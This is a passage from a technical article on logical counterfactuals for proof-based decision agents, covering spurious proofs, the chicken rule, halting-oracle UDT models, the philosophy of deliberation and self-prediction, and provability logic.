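PA does not prove the opposite conditional, so the wrong one counts as correct under the conjecture. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. If we limit the length of the agent's proof search, PA does prove that action 1 yields 10, but that proof is too long for the agent to find, while the misleading proof stays short. The fourth question on the list doesn't expose the misleading proof either, because that proof uses the payoff for action 1. Its first step is at fault, because it infers the cause of the action from the action. Pearl's causal graphs avoid such inferences by cutting the links from an act to its causes, and *A Counterexample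 to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* notes that logic has no good counterpart to this operation.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the idea by adding the consistency of PA as a premise and scoring a conclusion on how short its proof is compared with the proof of its negation. If we assume that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1, the value 10 follows quickly from the world's code, whereas a proof of any other value must go through Gödel's theorem. The score therefore favours the intuitive answer in this example, but an update to the post reports a further counterexample that defeats this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a method that gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds.

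A well-defined answer may still be wrong, and there is no agreed standard for checking it. Garrabrant left "legitimate counterfactual consequence" undefined and explained it with examples. In Newcomb's problem, "the opaque box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one.

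## Blocking misleading proofs

Slepnev's first agent relies on an arbitrary length limit to avoid finding misleading proofs. Nesov found a more direct protection, which he stated in April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. A sound theory can't prove such a sentence about an agent that follows this rule, because the agent would make it false. This rules out misleading proofs that start by refuting "the agent takes this action". Slepnev described the agent as playing chicken with the universe, and Nesov called the condition the chicken rule.

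### The agent with a halting oracle

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent has the code of A() and U() and uses the oracle only to ask what a formal theory proves. With PA as the theory, it works as follows:

1. For each possible action a, ask whether PA proves that A() is not a. If it does, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
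3. Return the action with the highest u.

Slepnev uses two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that PA proves the two intended theorems from the code of U() alone: returning 1 yields 1,000,000, and returning 2 yields 1,000.

The other lemma is that PA proves no further utility for either action. Suppose PA also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 42".

1. Together with the intended theorem, this implies that if A() = 1, then 42 = 1,000,000. PA therefore proves that A() is not 1.
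2. The agent discovers this when it applies the chicken rule, and returns 1.
3. PA has then proved a false sentence, so it is unsound.

If PA is sound, the agent therefore finds exactly one utility for each action. It compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, returns 1 and gets 1,000,000. The same proof covers the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

Slepnev first wrote that the last step makes PA inconsistent, then weakened this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. For an agent without an oracle, "inconsistent" would have been right, because PA proves the output of every ordinary program that halts. The oracle agent's output can depend on the answer "there is no such proof", which PA often can't prove. PA could therefore prove something false about this agent without being inconsistent.

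The model depends on this gap in what PA can prove. A() = 1 is true, but PA can't prove it. If PA did, it would also prove that A() is not 2, and the agent would return 2. PA can't prove the second lemma either. A reader can accept both conclusions because she assumes that PA is sound, an assumption that can't be justified within PA.

The result defines "best action" in a deterministic world. If PA proves a single utility for each action, the best action is the one with the highest proved utility, and the agent always takes it. This definition depends on the theory. If PA proves no utility for some action, the agent gives up, even if a stronger theory could prove one. A reader suggested counting such actions as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a procedure but didn't want to call its choice optimal. He noted that unprovable utilities are common in games between non-identical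 players.

Nesov at first saw a more general use for the rule. Since PA refutes none of the possible actions, adding the axiom "A() = a" to PA gives a consistent theory for every a, and each theory could describe what would happen if the agent did a. He soon found this less interesting than he had hoped. Replacing the agent with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse gives the same theories, but anyone who can find every place in the world where the agent must be replaced has already worked out how the world depends on the agent.

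Any other axiom the agent accepts must also be true. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* imagines an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose, so that a brain scan can show in advance that it will choose 5. If an agent with the chicken rule added "I will choose 5" to its theory, it would prove that it won't choose 10 and would therefore choose 10, making the added axiom false.

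### Random errors as an alternative

In the discussion of Slepnev's post, a reader proposed a different protection. In its proofs, the agent would assume that every agent in the world, including itself, has a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random. No action would then have probability zero, so the agent could always reason about what follows from each action. The agent wouldn't have to randomise its own actions.

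Whether this works depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose each of the two calls to A() in Newcomb's problem has a separate 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a coin toss, and that A() otherwise returns 2. The predictor's call then returns 1 half a per cent of the time, whatever the other call returns. Taking one box is worth 0.005 × 1,000,000 = 5,000, and taking both is worth 6,000, so the agent takes both, for the same reason as a causal agent. If a single error instead replaces both calls with the same coin toss, the box is full whenever the agent takes one box, and taking one box is worth 1,000,000. Slepnev therefore objected that the copies would need correlated errors, which he thought unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

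### Guarding a finite search

No one can build a halting oracle, so the rule also needs a version for ordinary programs. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, derives one from the standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem. If there were a universal predictor, a program could use it to predict its own behavior and then do the opposite. The same trick works against weaker predictors that do exist, including the agent's own proof search, provided the agent can simulate them. This need not make the predictor wrong, since it may fail to reach a prediction.

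PA eventually proves what an ordinary program returns, so the agent only needs to avoid finding that proof before it acts. Suppose the intended proofs in Newcomb's problem are at most 1,000 symbols long, and the agent checks proofs in order of length. The programmer makes the agent first search all proofs up to some guarded length and, if it finds a proof about its own action, act so that the proof's conclusion is false. If the theory is sound, the agent finds no such proof.

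A guard of 1,000 symbols stops the agent from learning its action too early. With a longer guard, one can also prove that the agent won't find a second, misleading utility:

1. Suppose that "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" both have proofs of at most 1,000 symbols.
2. Joining them gives a proof that A() is not 1, with a little over 2,000 symbols.
3. If the guard extends to 2,100 symbols, say, the agent finds this proof and returns 1.
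4. The theory has then proved a falsehood, so a sound theory has no such pair of proofs.

This gives the same guarantee as the oracle version, but the programmer has to know in advance how long the intended proofs are. One reader pointed out a possible circularity. The guarded length is part of the agent's code, so extending it may lengthen the proofs about the agent, which would require a longer guard. Nesov accepted that this can happen. It doesn't happen in the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, where the intended proofs don't use the agent's code. But in world2() the agent has to prove that agent2() matches it, and that proof may well get longer as the guard does.

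The guard applies only to unconditional statements about the agent's action. The agent may still prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which it needs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nesov suggested that controlling an event might mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it by assuming a particular action.

### Setting the guard during the search

*A model of UDT without proof limits* lets the agent work out the guarded length for itself:

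1. Search until there is a proved utility for each action. Let L be the length of the longest proof used.
2. Search all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L, for a proof that A() is not some action a. If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest proved utility.

Slepnev's example is a world that returns 5 if A() = 1 and 10 otherwise. Suppose the agent first finds a spurious proof that returning 2 yields 0. A proof must at least state its conclusion, so L is probably greater than the length of U()'s code. If L is 200, the agent goes on to search proofs of up to 10^200 symbols. That limit is more than enough for the intended proof that returning 2 yields 10, and for the short step to "A() is not 2", which follows because the two results contradict each other. The agent would find the proof that A() is not 2 and then return 2, making the proof's conclusion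 false. A sound theory cannot prove a false statement, so the agent never finds the spurious proof in its initial search. It finds the intended theorems and returns 2.

A reader asked why L + 1 wouldn't work as well as 10^L. If a spurious proof works by first refuting "A() = 2", the refutation is shorter than the whole proof, so even the smaller guard would catch it. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice but said that a larger guard makes it easier to prove things about the agent. Nesov added that with L + 1, two theorems that give one action different utilities might have proofs of almost the same length, so there would be little reason to consider the shorter one natural. A guard of 10^L ensures that any rival proof is far longer.

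The method fails if the intended proof is so much longer than the spurious one that it lies beyond the guard. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct such a world, though he hadn't found an example. The proof that the agent chooses well also depends on how the programmer wrote U(), and may fail for another program with the same output. He didn't mind this, because he didn't want to treat all world programs with the same output as the same decision problem. Without the oracle, the agent also searches forever if the theory proves no utility for some action, whereas the oracle agent learns that it should give up.

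In February 2023, a forum post presented a similar idea as a new solution to spurious proofs for functional decision theory. The agent would take any action that it proved it wouldn't take. A commenter pointed out that the chicken rule had done this for proof-based agents since 2011, and the poster accepted this and linked to the reply at the top of the post. The poster had felt that it was "cheating" to give a program an oracle whose answers its formal theory couldn't decide, and hadn't known how long an agent without one would need to search. According to the commenter, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length removes the need for the oracle, and agents formulated in provability logic don't need the chicken rule as a separate step.

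### Which search orders go wrong

Benson-Tilsen also analyzed the general behavior of the previous section's oracle agent, which lacks the rule and records the first provable utility it tests for each action. The analysis assumes that there are finitely many actions, that utility depends only on the action taken, and that PA proves what utility each action yields.

Under these assumptions, if PA doesn't refute an action, only the action's true utility has a proof, so the agent records that utility. If PA does refute the action, every utility has a proof, so the agent records the first one it tests. The agent's choice therefore depends on two numbers for each action, the true utility and the utility it tests first.

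An action Y dominates an action X if both of Y's numbers are higher than the utility that the agent tests first for X. A fixed ranking of the actions settles ties. By Löb's theorem, the agent never takes a dominated action.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take X. The agent then records the first utility it tests for X.
2. For Y, it records either the first utility it tests or the true one. Both are higher than what it recorded for X.
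3. It therefore doesn't take X.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take X, then the agent doesn't take X". By Löb's theorem, it proves that the agent doesn't take X.

According to the full theorem, exactly one action is "safe", and the agent takes it. A safe action dominates every action with higher utility, and no action with lower utility dominates it. With only two actions, the agent therefore takes the worse one exactly when the worse one dominates the better one.

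In the five-and-ten problem, taking 5 is the worse action and yields a utility of 5. It dominates taking 10 if the first utility tested for taking 10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility tested for taking 5.

| Tested first for taking 5 | Tested first for taking 10 | Does taking 5 dominate? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes: 5 and 5 are both above 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | Yes: 5 and 10 are both above 0 | 5 |
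| 0 | 5 | No: 0 is below 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | No: 5 is below 10 | 10 |

The third order gives the right answer here only because of the payoffs. If the order stays the same but the action that used to pay 5 now pays 1,000, the agent still tests 0 first for that action. The other action has a true utility of 10, and the agent tests 5 first for it. Both 10 and 5 are above 0, so the other action dominates, and the agent takes 10 dollars instead of 1,000. Raising the 1,000 to a million would make no difference, because the condition for domination doesn't involve the true utility of the dominated action.

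The last order does not have this weakness. If the agent tests the highest possible utility first for every action, no true utility can exceed it, so no worse action dominates a better one. If there is no highest utility, Benson-Tilsen adds a symbol ∞ that ranks above every number and has the agent test that first. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA refuted any action, the agent would record ∞ for it. The agent would then have to take an action with ∞ recorded, but PA would have refuted that action, so PA would be unsound. If PA is sound, it therefore refutes no action, and the agent records only true utilities.

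The corollary, under the heading "Playing chicken is the only way to win", is that no other search order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. An order like the third one can still succeed in a particular world. The corollary doesn't apply to agents that use a different procedure, such as the lower-bound agent of *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, which uses a time limit instead of the chicken rule.

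A later theorem covers many more procedures. It applies to any agent that learns about the world only by asking an oracle which utilities PA proves for which actions, and that halts on every consistent set of answers. If such an agent gets the best available utility in every simple world, where the utility of each action is looked up in a table, then it must use the chicken rule. If the agent lacks the rule for some action, PA can again prove that the agent doesn't take that action. The proof doesn't use the action's utility, so the agent also fails to take the action in another simple world where it has the highest utility. The agent may test the actions in any order, and the order may depend on what it has learned about the actions already tested.

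This theorem also requires PA to prove a definite utility for each action, which rules out most worlds that contain another agent with an oracle. To prove what such an agent will do, PA would often have to prove that the oracle doesn't answer "yes" to everything, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

### Copies that check their actions in different orders

The description of the oracle agent doesn't specify the order in which it applies the chicken rule to its actions. In March 2013, the LessWrong user Karl, who had proposed the lower-bound agent, showed that this order can matter. For a single agent the omission seems harmless, since a sound theory never triggers the rule. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* examines Slepnev's model in detail, and one commenter on it observed that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" should affect only the chicken step.

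In Karl's example, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Their programs are the same except that agent A first checks whether PA proves that it doesn't defect, while agent B first checks whether PA proves that it doesn't cooperate. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but A gives up when it plays B.

The proof uses the enlarged theory from the background section, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA proves a contradiction. That theory is consistent and proves everything PA proves.

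1. In the enlarged theory, every sentence is provable in PA. The first question that each agent asks therefore gets the answer "yes", so A defects and B cooperates. A gets 5 and B gets 0.
2. PA therefore can't prove that A's defection yields anything other than 5. If it did, the enlarged theory would give A two different payoffs. For the same reason, PA can't prove that B's cooperation yields anything other than 0.
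3. In reality PA is sound, so neither agent triggers the chicken rule. B could cooperate only if cooperation had the highest proved utility. The only utility it could prove for cooperation is 0, the lowest payoff in the game, so B doesn't cooperate.
4. Suppose A doesn't give up. It must then have proved that defection yields 5, the highest payoff, so it defects. Since PA is sound, A really gets 5, which means that B cooperates.
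5. This contradicts step 3, so A gives up.

PA is consistent but can't prove that it is, so any theorem it proves about the agents must also hold under the false supposition that PA is inconsistent. More generally, the only utility PA can prove for the action an agent checks first is the one the agent would get if PA were inconsistent. This restriction does no harm when the players are exact copies, because they make the same move under that supposition too.

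Slepnev replied that he had claimed success only against identical programs. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself that has an innocent-looking modification, even though it can't prove that the copy won't exploit it. In his view, the basic idea of updateless decision theory involves a single player looking for exact logical counterparts of itself, and games between different players probably need some new insight.

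Other commenters looked for a version without the ordering problem. One suggested that the agent go through the theorems of PA and return an action as soon as it finds a theorem ruling it out. But two agents might go through the theorems in different orders, which brings back the problem unless PA can prove that they would react to the same action.

Another suggestion was to use lower bounds with a more powerful oracle and no time limit. The agent would return the action with the highest provable bound, and report an error if there was no highest one. Karl showed that Löb's theorem defeats this design. Suppose PA proves that the agent reports an error. Then PA proves that the agent takes none of the possible actions, so by explosion it proves every lower bound for every action. There is then no highest bound, so the agent reports an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's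 theorem PA proves that the agent reports an error, and the agent does. Even with the better oracle Dai suggested, the agent therefore still needs something like the chicken rule.

### Moving the choice into the axioms

The chicken rule does not stop an outside supplier from selecting a valid but misleading proof for the agent to act on. In response, Nesov suggested in May 2012 that if whoever controls the proofs can override the agent's decision rule, the formal theory should make the decision and the agent should only carry it out. He called such a theory a consequentialist formal system.

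A theory "decides" by having some theorems rather than others. Nesov added an axiom of the following form for every sentence S and every utility u, where □ means provability in the new theory itself:

[(□S → U = u) and U ≤ u] → S

In words, if proving S would lead to utility u, and no higher utility is possible, then S holds. Suppose returning 1 gives utility 10, returning 2 gives utility 5, and the theory proves U ≤ 10. The programmer introduces a sentence B with no meaning of its own. The agent returns 1 if it finds a proof of B and 2 if it finds a proof of not-B. If B is provable, the agent returns 1 and U = 10, so the axiom for B implies B. The agent finds the proof and returns 1.

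The relevant conditionals now begin with "if it is provable that" instead of "if the agent does". If the theory proves that the agent returns 1, this refutes "the agent returns 2". The new wording was intended to stop explosion from then producing arbitrary claims about the other option, since the same proof would not refute "not-B is provable".

A commenter soon found a short derivation that breaks the theory. Let C be the contradiction 0 = 1, and take the axiom for C with u = 10.

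1. The theory already proves U ≤ 10, so the axiom reduces to: if (□C → U = 10), then C.
2. If □C is false, then "□C → U = 10" is true because its premise is false, and C follows. The theory therefore proves that if □C is false, then C holds.
3. C is refutable, so the theory proves □C. In other words, it proves that it is inconsistent.
4. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the theory proves □S for every sentence S.
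5. With □S in place, each axiom reduces to: if U = u, then S.
6. If the theory can show that U has one of finitely many values, S follows in every case. The theory therefore proves every sentence and is inconsistent.

The trouble comes from using the axiom backwards, inferring from "S is false" that the condition is false. The commenter suggested replacing the axiom with a rule of inference that allows only the forward step from the condition to S, but wasn't confident this would be enough. Nesov preferred to keep the standard rules of logic if possible. Another reader proposed restricting the axioms to sentences without content, such as B.

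That restriction would block the derivation from 0 = 1, but it would not fix a fault that Nesov had already described. Once the theory proves B, it also proves □B and hence U = 10. "If not-B is provable, then U = 10" is now true because its conclusion is true. If the theory also has an axiom for not-B, that axiom yields not-B, which makes the theory inconsistent. Nesov thought this might not matter much, since it happens only after the best utility has been secured. The axioms also require the theory to specify the highest possible utility and prove that some sentence would achieve it, so they don't cover choices that are merely better than the alternatives.

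The approach was attractive partly because a single theorem could settle what several agents do. In a coordination problem from Dai, two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2 and must choose different actions. Each copy follows its own undefined sentence, T1 or T2, and both do well if the theory proves one sentence and refutes the other. But "T1 and not T2" and "T2 and not T1" are equally good, so the axioms support both, and they contradict each other. If the theory can't predict what the copies would do after such a contradiction, it can't prove that either theorem leads to the best utility, and the axioms may yield neither.

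## What the agent may believe about its own choice

The chicken rule keeps a sound theory from proving in advance what the agent will do. This looks like a defect, because an agent with its own source code should know itself better than anyone else does. In an older debate, philosophers disagree about whether people can predict their own choices while making them, and some hold that nobody who is really deliberating can.

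A choice between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar bill will test the arguments. Suppose Ruth can take either bill and prefers more money to less. While she deliberates, may she believe there is a 90 percent probability that she will take the 10?

### Levi's bet

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces the view that agents cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating to Wolfgang Spohn. In 1977 he wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's control. Isaac Levi named the thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction".

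*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak thesis and a strong one. Under the weak thesis, each option must remain a serious possibility for Ruth while she deliberates. She may be certain that she will take one of the two bills, but she must not be certain which. Under the strong thesis, she should assign no probability at all to "I will take the 10".

Levi argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose somebody offers Ruth, at a price of P dollars, a bet that pays 4 dollars if she takes the 10. She now has four options:

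| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 10 | 14 − P | 10 |
| Take the 5 | 5 − P | 5 |

At any price below 4 dollars, her best option is to accept the bet and take the 10. She would therefore pay up to the full 4 dollars, which is a betting rate of 1.

1. If her betting rate measures her probability, Ruth is certain that she will take the 10.
2. By the weak thesis, taking the 5 is then not an option for her.
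3. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the options Ruth has are always just the ones that are rational to choose.
4. Principles of rational choice therefore never rule anything out.

Levi rejects this result because it leaves a theory of choice with nothing to do, though he does not call it contradictory. He avoids it by prohibiting the probabilities. Ruth could still have a probability that played no part in her bets or expected values, but he calls such a number a "useless epiphenomenon". Taking the 10 is worth 10 dollars to her whether she thinks she is 90 per cent or 10 per cent likely to take it.

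Bets on the worse option give even stranger results. If Ruth pays P for a bet that pays 20 dollars when she takes the 5, taking the 5 leaves her with 25 − P, which beats 10 at any price below 15. Her betting rate for taking the 5 is therefore 0.75. With a prize of 100 dollars it is 0.95, and with a prize of 4 dollars it is 0. Summarising Spohn and Levi's case in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) explains that willingness to bet on one's own act depends on the gain from the bet together with what the act was already worth, not on the odds.

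Rabinowicz concludes only that probabilities and betting rates are less tightly connected than they seem. He also doubts the first step of Levi's argument. If Ruth isn't sure that she would take the 10 after buying the bet, she may not want to pay almost 4 dollars for the bet. Levi replies that "buy the bet and take the 10" is a single option under her control, so this doubt can't arise. He treats a bet considered on its own as a different situation, such as betting on Monday about what she will take on Friday, and there he allows her to assign a probability to her choice.

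This reply preserves the calculation but weakens the argument. If the bet only reveals which bill Ruth prefers, it can't show that she has no opinion about which one she will take. The argument is left with only the claim that such an opinion would be useless.

Levi also uses the thesis against Newcomb's problem. Suppose we know only that 99 per cent of the being's predictions of each kind come true. If it predicts one-boxing half the time, the million is in the box for 99 per cent of those who take one box. If it predicts one-boxing only once in 100 times, the million is there for only 50 per cent of them. The agent therefore needs a probability for each prediction to evaluate her acts, but these probabilities also determine how probable each act is. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem. His objection doesn't affect versions that state how probable each prediction is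 given each act.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, whose 2002 and 2007 papers Liu and Price discuss, agrees with Levi that "I will probably take the 10, so I should" is bad reasoning. He thinks Ruth can avoid it just by leaving the probability of an act out of the calculation of its expected utility. He uses these probabilities instead to explain how deliberation leads to action.

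In Joyce's model, Ruth might begin by thinking she is equally likely to decide on the 5 or the 10. As she sees that the 10 is worth more, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Her belief about her own decision can make itself true, so each rise in confidence provides its own evidence. The same reasoning about the weather would be wishful thinking. Ruth may therefore ignore older evidence about what she will decide, such as having taken the 5 on nine of the last ten occasions. Joyce calls this the evidential autonomy thesis.

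Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rejects the ban on probabilities altogether. Three of his objections apply to Ruth as follows:

- In the morning she thinks it 90 per cent probable that she will take the 10. When she starts to deliberate, this probability vanishes, and afterwards she has one again. Neither change follows the standard rule for updating on evidence.
- The gap spreads. If her brother will be annoyed just in case she takes the 5, she can't have a probability for his being annoyed either.
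- A friend who is watching may have a probability for her choice. Ruth has the friend's evidence and also knows her own will, so it is odd that she may not have one.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning, and a detective thinking over new evidence is between opinions. Ruth is also between opinions, as is anyone who relies on her for a view about her brother.

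Liu and Price find a deeper reason in what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes it is raining, she considers the weather, not her state of mind. If someone asks which bill she is about to take, she considers which is better, and she gains knowledge about herself by deciding. They imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. A phone might forecast a 90 per cent chance that he orders toast, but the phone isn't responsible for the choice, so its forecast is not part of his deliberation.

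On their account, Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about terminology. Joyce counts an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief, and Levi does not. Both deny that Ruth's record settles what she should now expect to do.

Ruth's choice is easy, and Vavova argues in *Deliberation and prediction* that the difficulty arises only with hard choices. She borrows Marušić's example of someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In a variant, the runner never gives up but has a 30 per cent chance of getting a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but the runner should not treat them alike, because persevering is up to her and winning the lottery is not. She can still use her record to plan, as a smoker who knows that quitting is hard can arrange for support. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates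 prediction but does not rule it out. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also finds that the arguments against self-prediction do not justify a complete ban.

### Certainty and degrees of belief

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) uses the term "happy cases" for those in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. If Ruth predicts that she will take the 10 and then takes it, nothing has gone wrong. The happy case is dangerous for an agent that acts on proofs, because a proof that it will take the 10 allows misleading proofs about taking the 5.

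The danger comes from the agent being certain that it won't take an action. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to taking the 10 and 0.1 to taking the 5, and knows that each bill pays its face value. The probability that it gets 5 dollars if it takes the 5 is 0.1/0.1 = 1, as it should be. The calculation breaks down only if taking the 5 has probability zero. The chicken rule therefore corresponds to Levi's weak thesis, since it keeps the theory from ruling out any action but allows degrees of belief.

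Levi's worry about certainty also has a counterpart in logic. An agent whose theory includes its goal as an axiom is like Levi's Ruth, who is certain that she will choose rationally, and the agent's theory turned out to be inconsistent.

An agent can still go wrong if it combines degrees of belief with the wrong reading of "if". The philosopher Frank Ramsey distinguished two readings in a 1929 passage that Liu and Price quote. He said a definite answer of the form "if I do p, q will result" can be read as "either not-p or q", where p is something the agent can make true or false. A moral argument has this form. For uncertain answers, Ramsey instead used the degree of belief in q given p.

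The probability of a material conditional ("either not A, or B") can be much higher than the probability of B given A. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of taking the 5 must give at least 90 per cent to "either I don't take the 10, or I get nothing", because it is at least 90 per cent sure that it won't take the 10. But the probability of getting nothing given that it takes the 10 is zero. Fallenstein's agent, which took 5 dollars instead of 1,000, used the probabilities of material conditionals.

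Joyce allows an agent to ignore evidence about itself, but this doesn't solve the logical problem either, because a proof about a copy of the agent can also mislead it, as in Garrabrant's example.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that an outside observer with full information about a free agent and its situation may still be unable to predict its action, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. The chicken rule limits prediction in this way, but only for a particular theory. PA can't prove what Slepnev's oracle agent does in Newcomb's problem, but a reader who assumes that PA is sound can work it out.

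### Two objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen objects that an agent with the rule seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. The debate about people gives only a partial defence of the rule. Ruth lacks a settled forecast because she is still choosing, whereas the agent lacks a proof because its code would make it act contrary to any proof it found. If the agent uses a halting oracle, PA also remains unable to prove which action it chose after it has acted.

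Adopting a stronger theory doesn't help the agent. Suppose it adds the assumption that PA is sound and searches for moral arguments in the enlarged theory. If that theory proves what the agent will do, misleading proofs become possible again, so the rule has to cover the enlarged theory too. Benson-Tilsen shows that no other search order guarantees the best action. He calls this "some small evidence" that the sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs, and takes it as a reason to study agents that don't.

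His other objection is that it is unclear whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep the rule or delete it. Without the rule, an agent with an unfavourable search order takes the 5, but the rule can look like dead code because it never takes effect in a sound theory.

The five-and-ten problem shows why the agent may be unable to see this. Suppose it must choose between keeping the rule and becoming the version that starts by testing utility 5 for taking 5 and utility 0 for taking 10.

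1. PA proves that the version without the rule takes the 5, so deletion has a proved utility of 5.
2. PA can't prove that the version with the rule takes the 10, because that proof would trigger the rule.
3. The agent may therefore have no proved utility for keeping the rule.

In that case, Slepnev's oracle agent gives up. If it counts an unproved utility as 0, as one of his readers suggested, it deletes the rule and ends with 5 dollars when it could have had 10. Other such agents might not delete the rule, since the result depends on their design and on what else PA proves about keeping it.

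### Knowledge about one's own knowledge

Replacing the agent's theory of proofs with a logic of knowledge does not always avoid these difficulties. Such logics write Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem causes problems for the most common ones once the agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves.

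Löb's proof needs such a sentence and the three facts about the box. If the box is read as "the agent knows", these facts are that the agent knows every theorem, knows whatever follows by modus ponens from what it knows, and, when it knows something, knows that it knows it (positive introspection). The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has all three, along with the Truth axiom that if the agent knows φ, then φ.

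Applied to Ruth, these assumptions lead to a contradiction:

1. By the Truth axiom, if Ruth knows that she will take the 5, she will take the 5.
2. This is a theorem, so Ruth knows it.
3. By Löb's theorem, Ruth knows that she will take the 5.
4. The same steps show that she knows she will take the 10.
5. By the Truth axiom, she takes the 5 and she takes the 10, although she can take only one.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, fails in the same way. It drops S5's axiom that people know what they don't know, but keeps positive introspection. The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces the Truth axiom with the weaker requirement that the agent never believe a contradiction. Since "the agent believes 0 = 1" is then refutable, the agent believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it believes 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with belief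 in place of proof. A system by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief fails for both.

Ahrenbach offers two replacement schemes. Both keep the Truth axiom for knowledge and consistency for belief, and both give up positive and negative introspection. Ruth may therefore know something without knowing that she knows it, or fail to know something without knowing that she fails to. The schemes differ in what they require of belief:

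- Reasonable Belief: if Ruth believes φ, she does not believe that she fails to know φ. She therefore can't hold the modest view "my lottery ticket will lose, but I don't know that it will".
- Supported Belief: if Ruth believes φ, she does not know that she fails to know φ. This weaker condition allows the modest view, unless she actually knows that she lacks the knowledge. It gives up some of the connection between believing something and taking oneself to know it.

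Neither scheme includes positive introspection, so Löb's theorem can't be derived from it in either one. But a shorter argument, the knower paradox, still applies. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "Ruth does not know N".

1. If Ruth knew N, the Truth axiom would make N true, and she would not know it. So she does not know N.
2. N is equivalent to this conclusion, so N is a theorem.
3. Ruth knows every theorem, so she knows N, which contradicts step 1.

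The argument uses only the Truth axiom and the rule that Ruth knows every theorem, and both schemes keep these. Ahrenbach wants to allow self-referential sentences, so dropping introspection is not enough to avoid the paradox. PA avoids it by having no counterpart of the Truth axiom, though it does have one of positive introspection.

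## Calculating the choice in provability logic

The previous sections used a new argument, often based on Löb's theorem, to work out what each design of oracle agent does. For many of these agents, one can instead follow a routine method of writing the agent and its world as formulas about provability, then computing which action's formula is true. The method uses provability logic (GL, after Gödel and Löb), which logicians have studied since the early 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has one unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge.

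### The axioms of GL

The formulas of GL contain letters p, q, ... for sentences, the usual connectives, the contradiction ⊥, its negation ⊤, and the box. The University of Pennsylvania's *Gödel–Löb Provability Logic* (2017) gives these axioms:

- every tautology of ordinary propositional logic
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules, which allow inferring B from A and A → B, and □A from a proved A. The last axiom is Löb's theorem in the form that PA itself can prove. These axioms already imply that □A implies □□A, so GL does not need a separate axiom for it.

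*A primer on provability logic*, a forum post written for people working on these agents, explains how GL relates to arithmetic. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, but no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it.

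If GL proves that two formulas are equivalent, either can replace the other anywhere, even under a box. If the equivalence is true but GL doesn't prove it, replacement under a box can fail. For example, ¬□⊥ ("PA is consistent") and ⊤ are equivalent because both are true. But □⊤ is true and □¬□⊥ is false, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Solving for a sentence that mentions itself

An agent's action depends on what PA proves about that action, so the formula for the action satisfies an equation with the same letter on both sides. Some equations of this kind do not determine the action, because no sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p.

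The fixed-point theorem covers the case where every p on the right-hand side is under a box. If F(p) is such a formula, there is a formula A without p for which GL proves A ↔ F(A). Any two solutions are provably equivalent. Here are four equations with their solutions:

| Equation | Solution |
|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | ⊥ |

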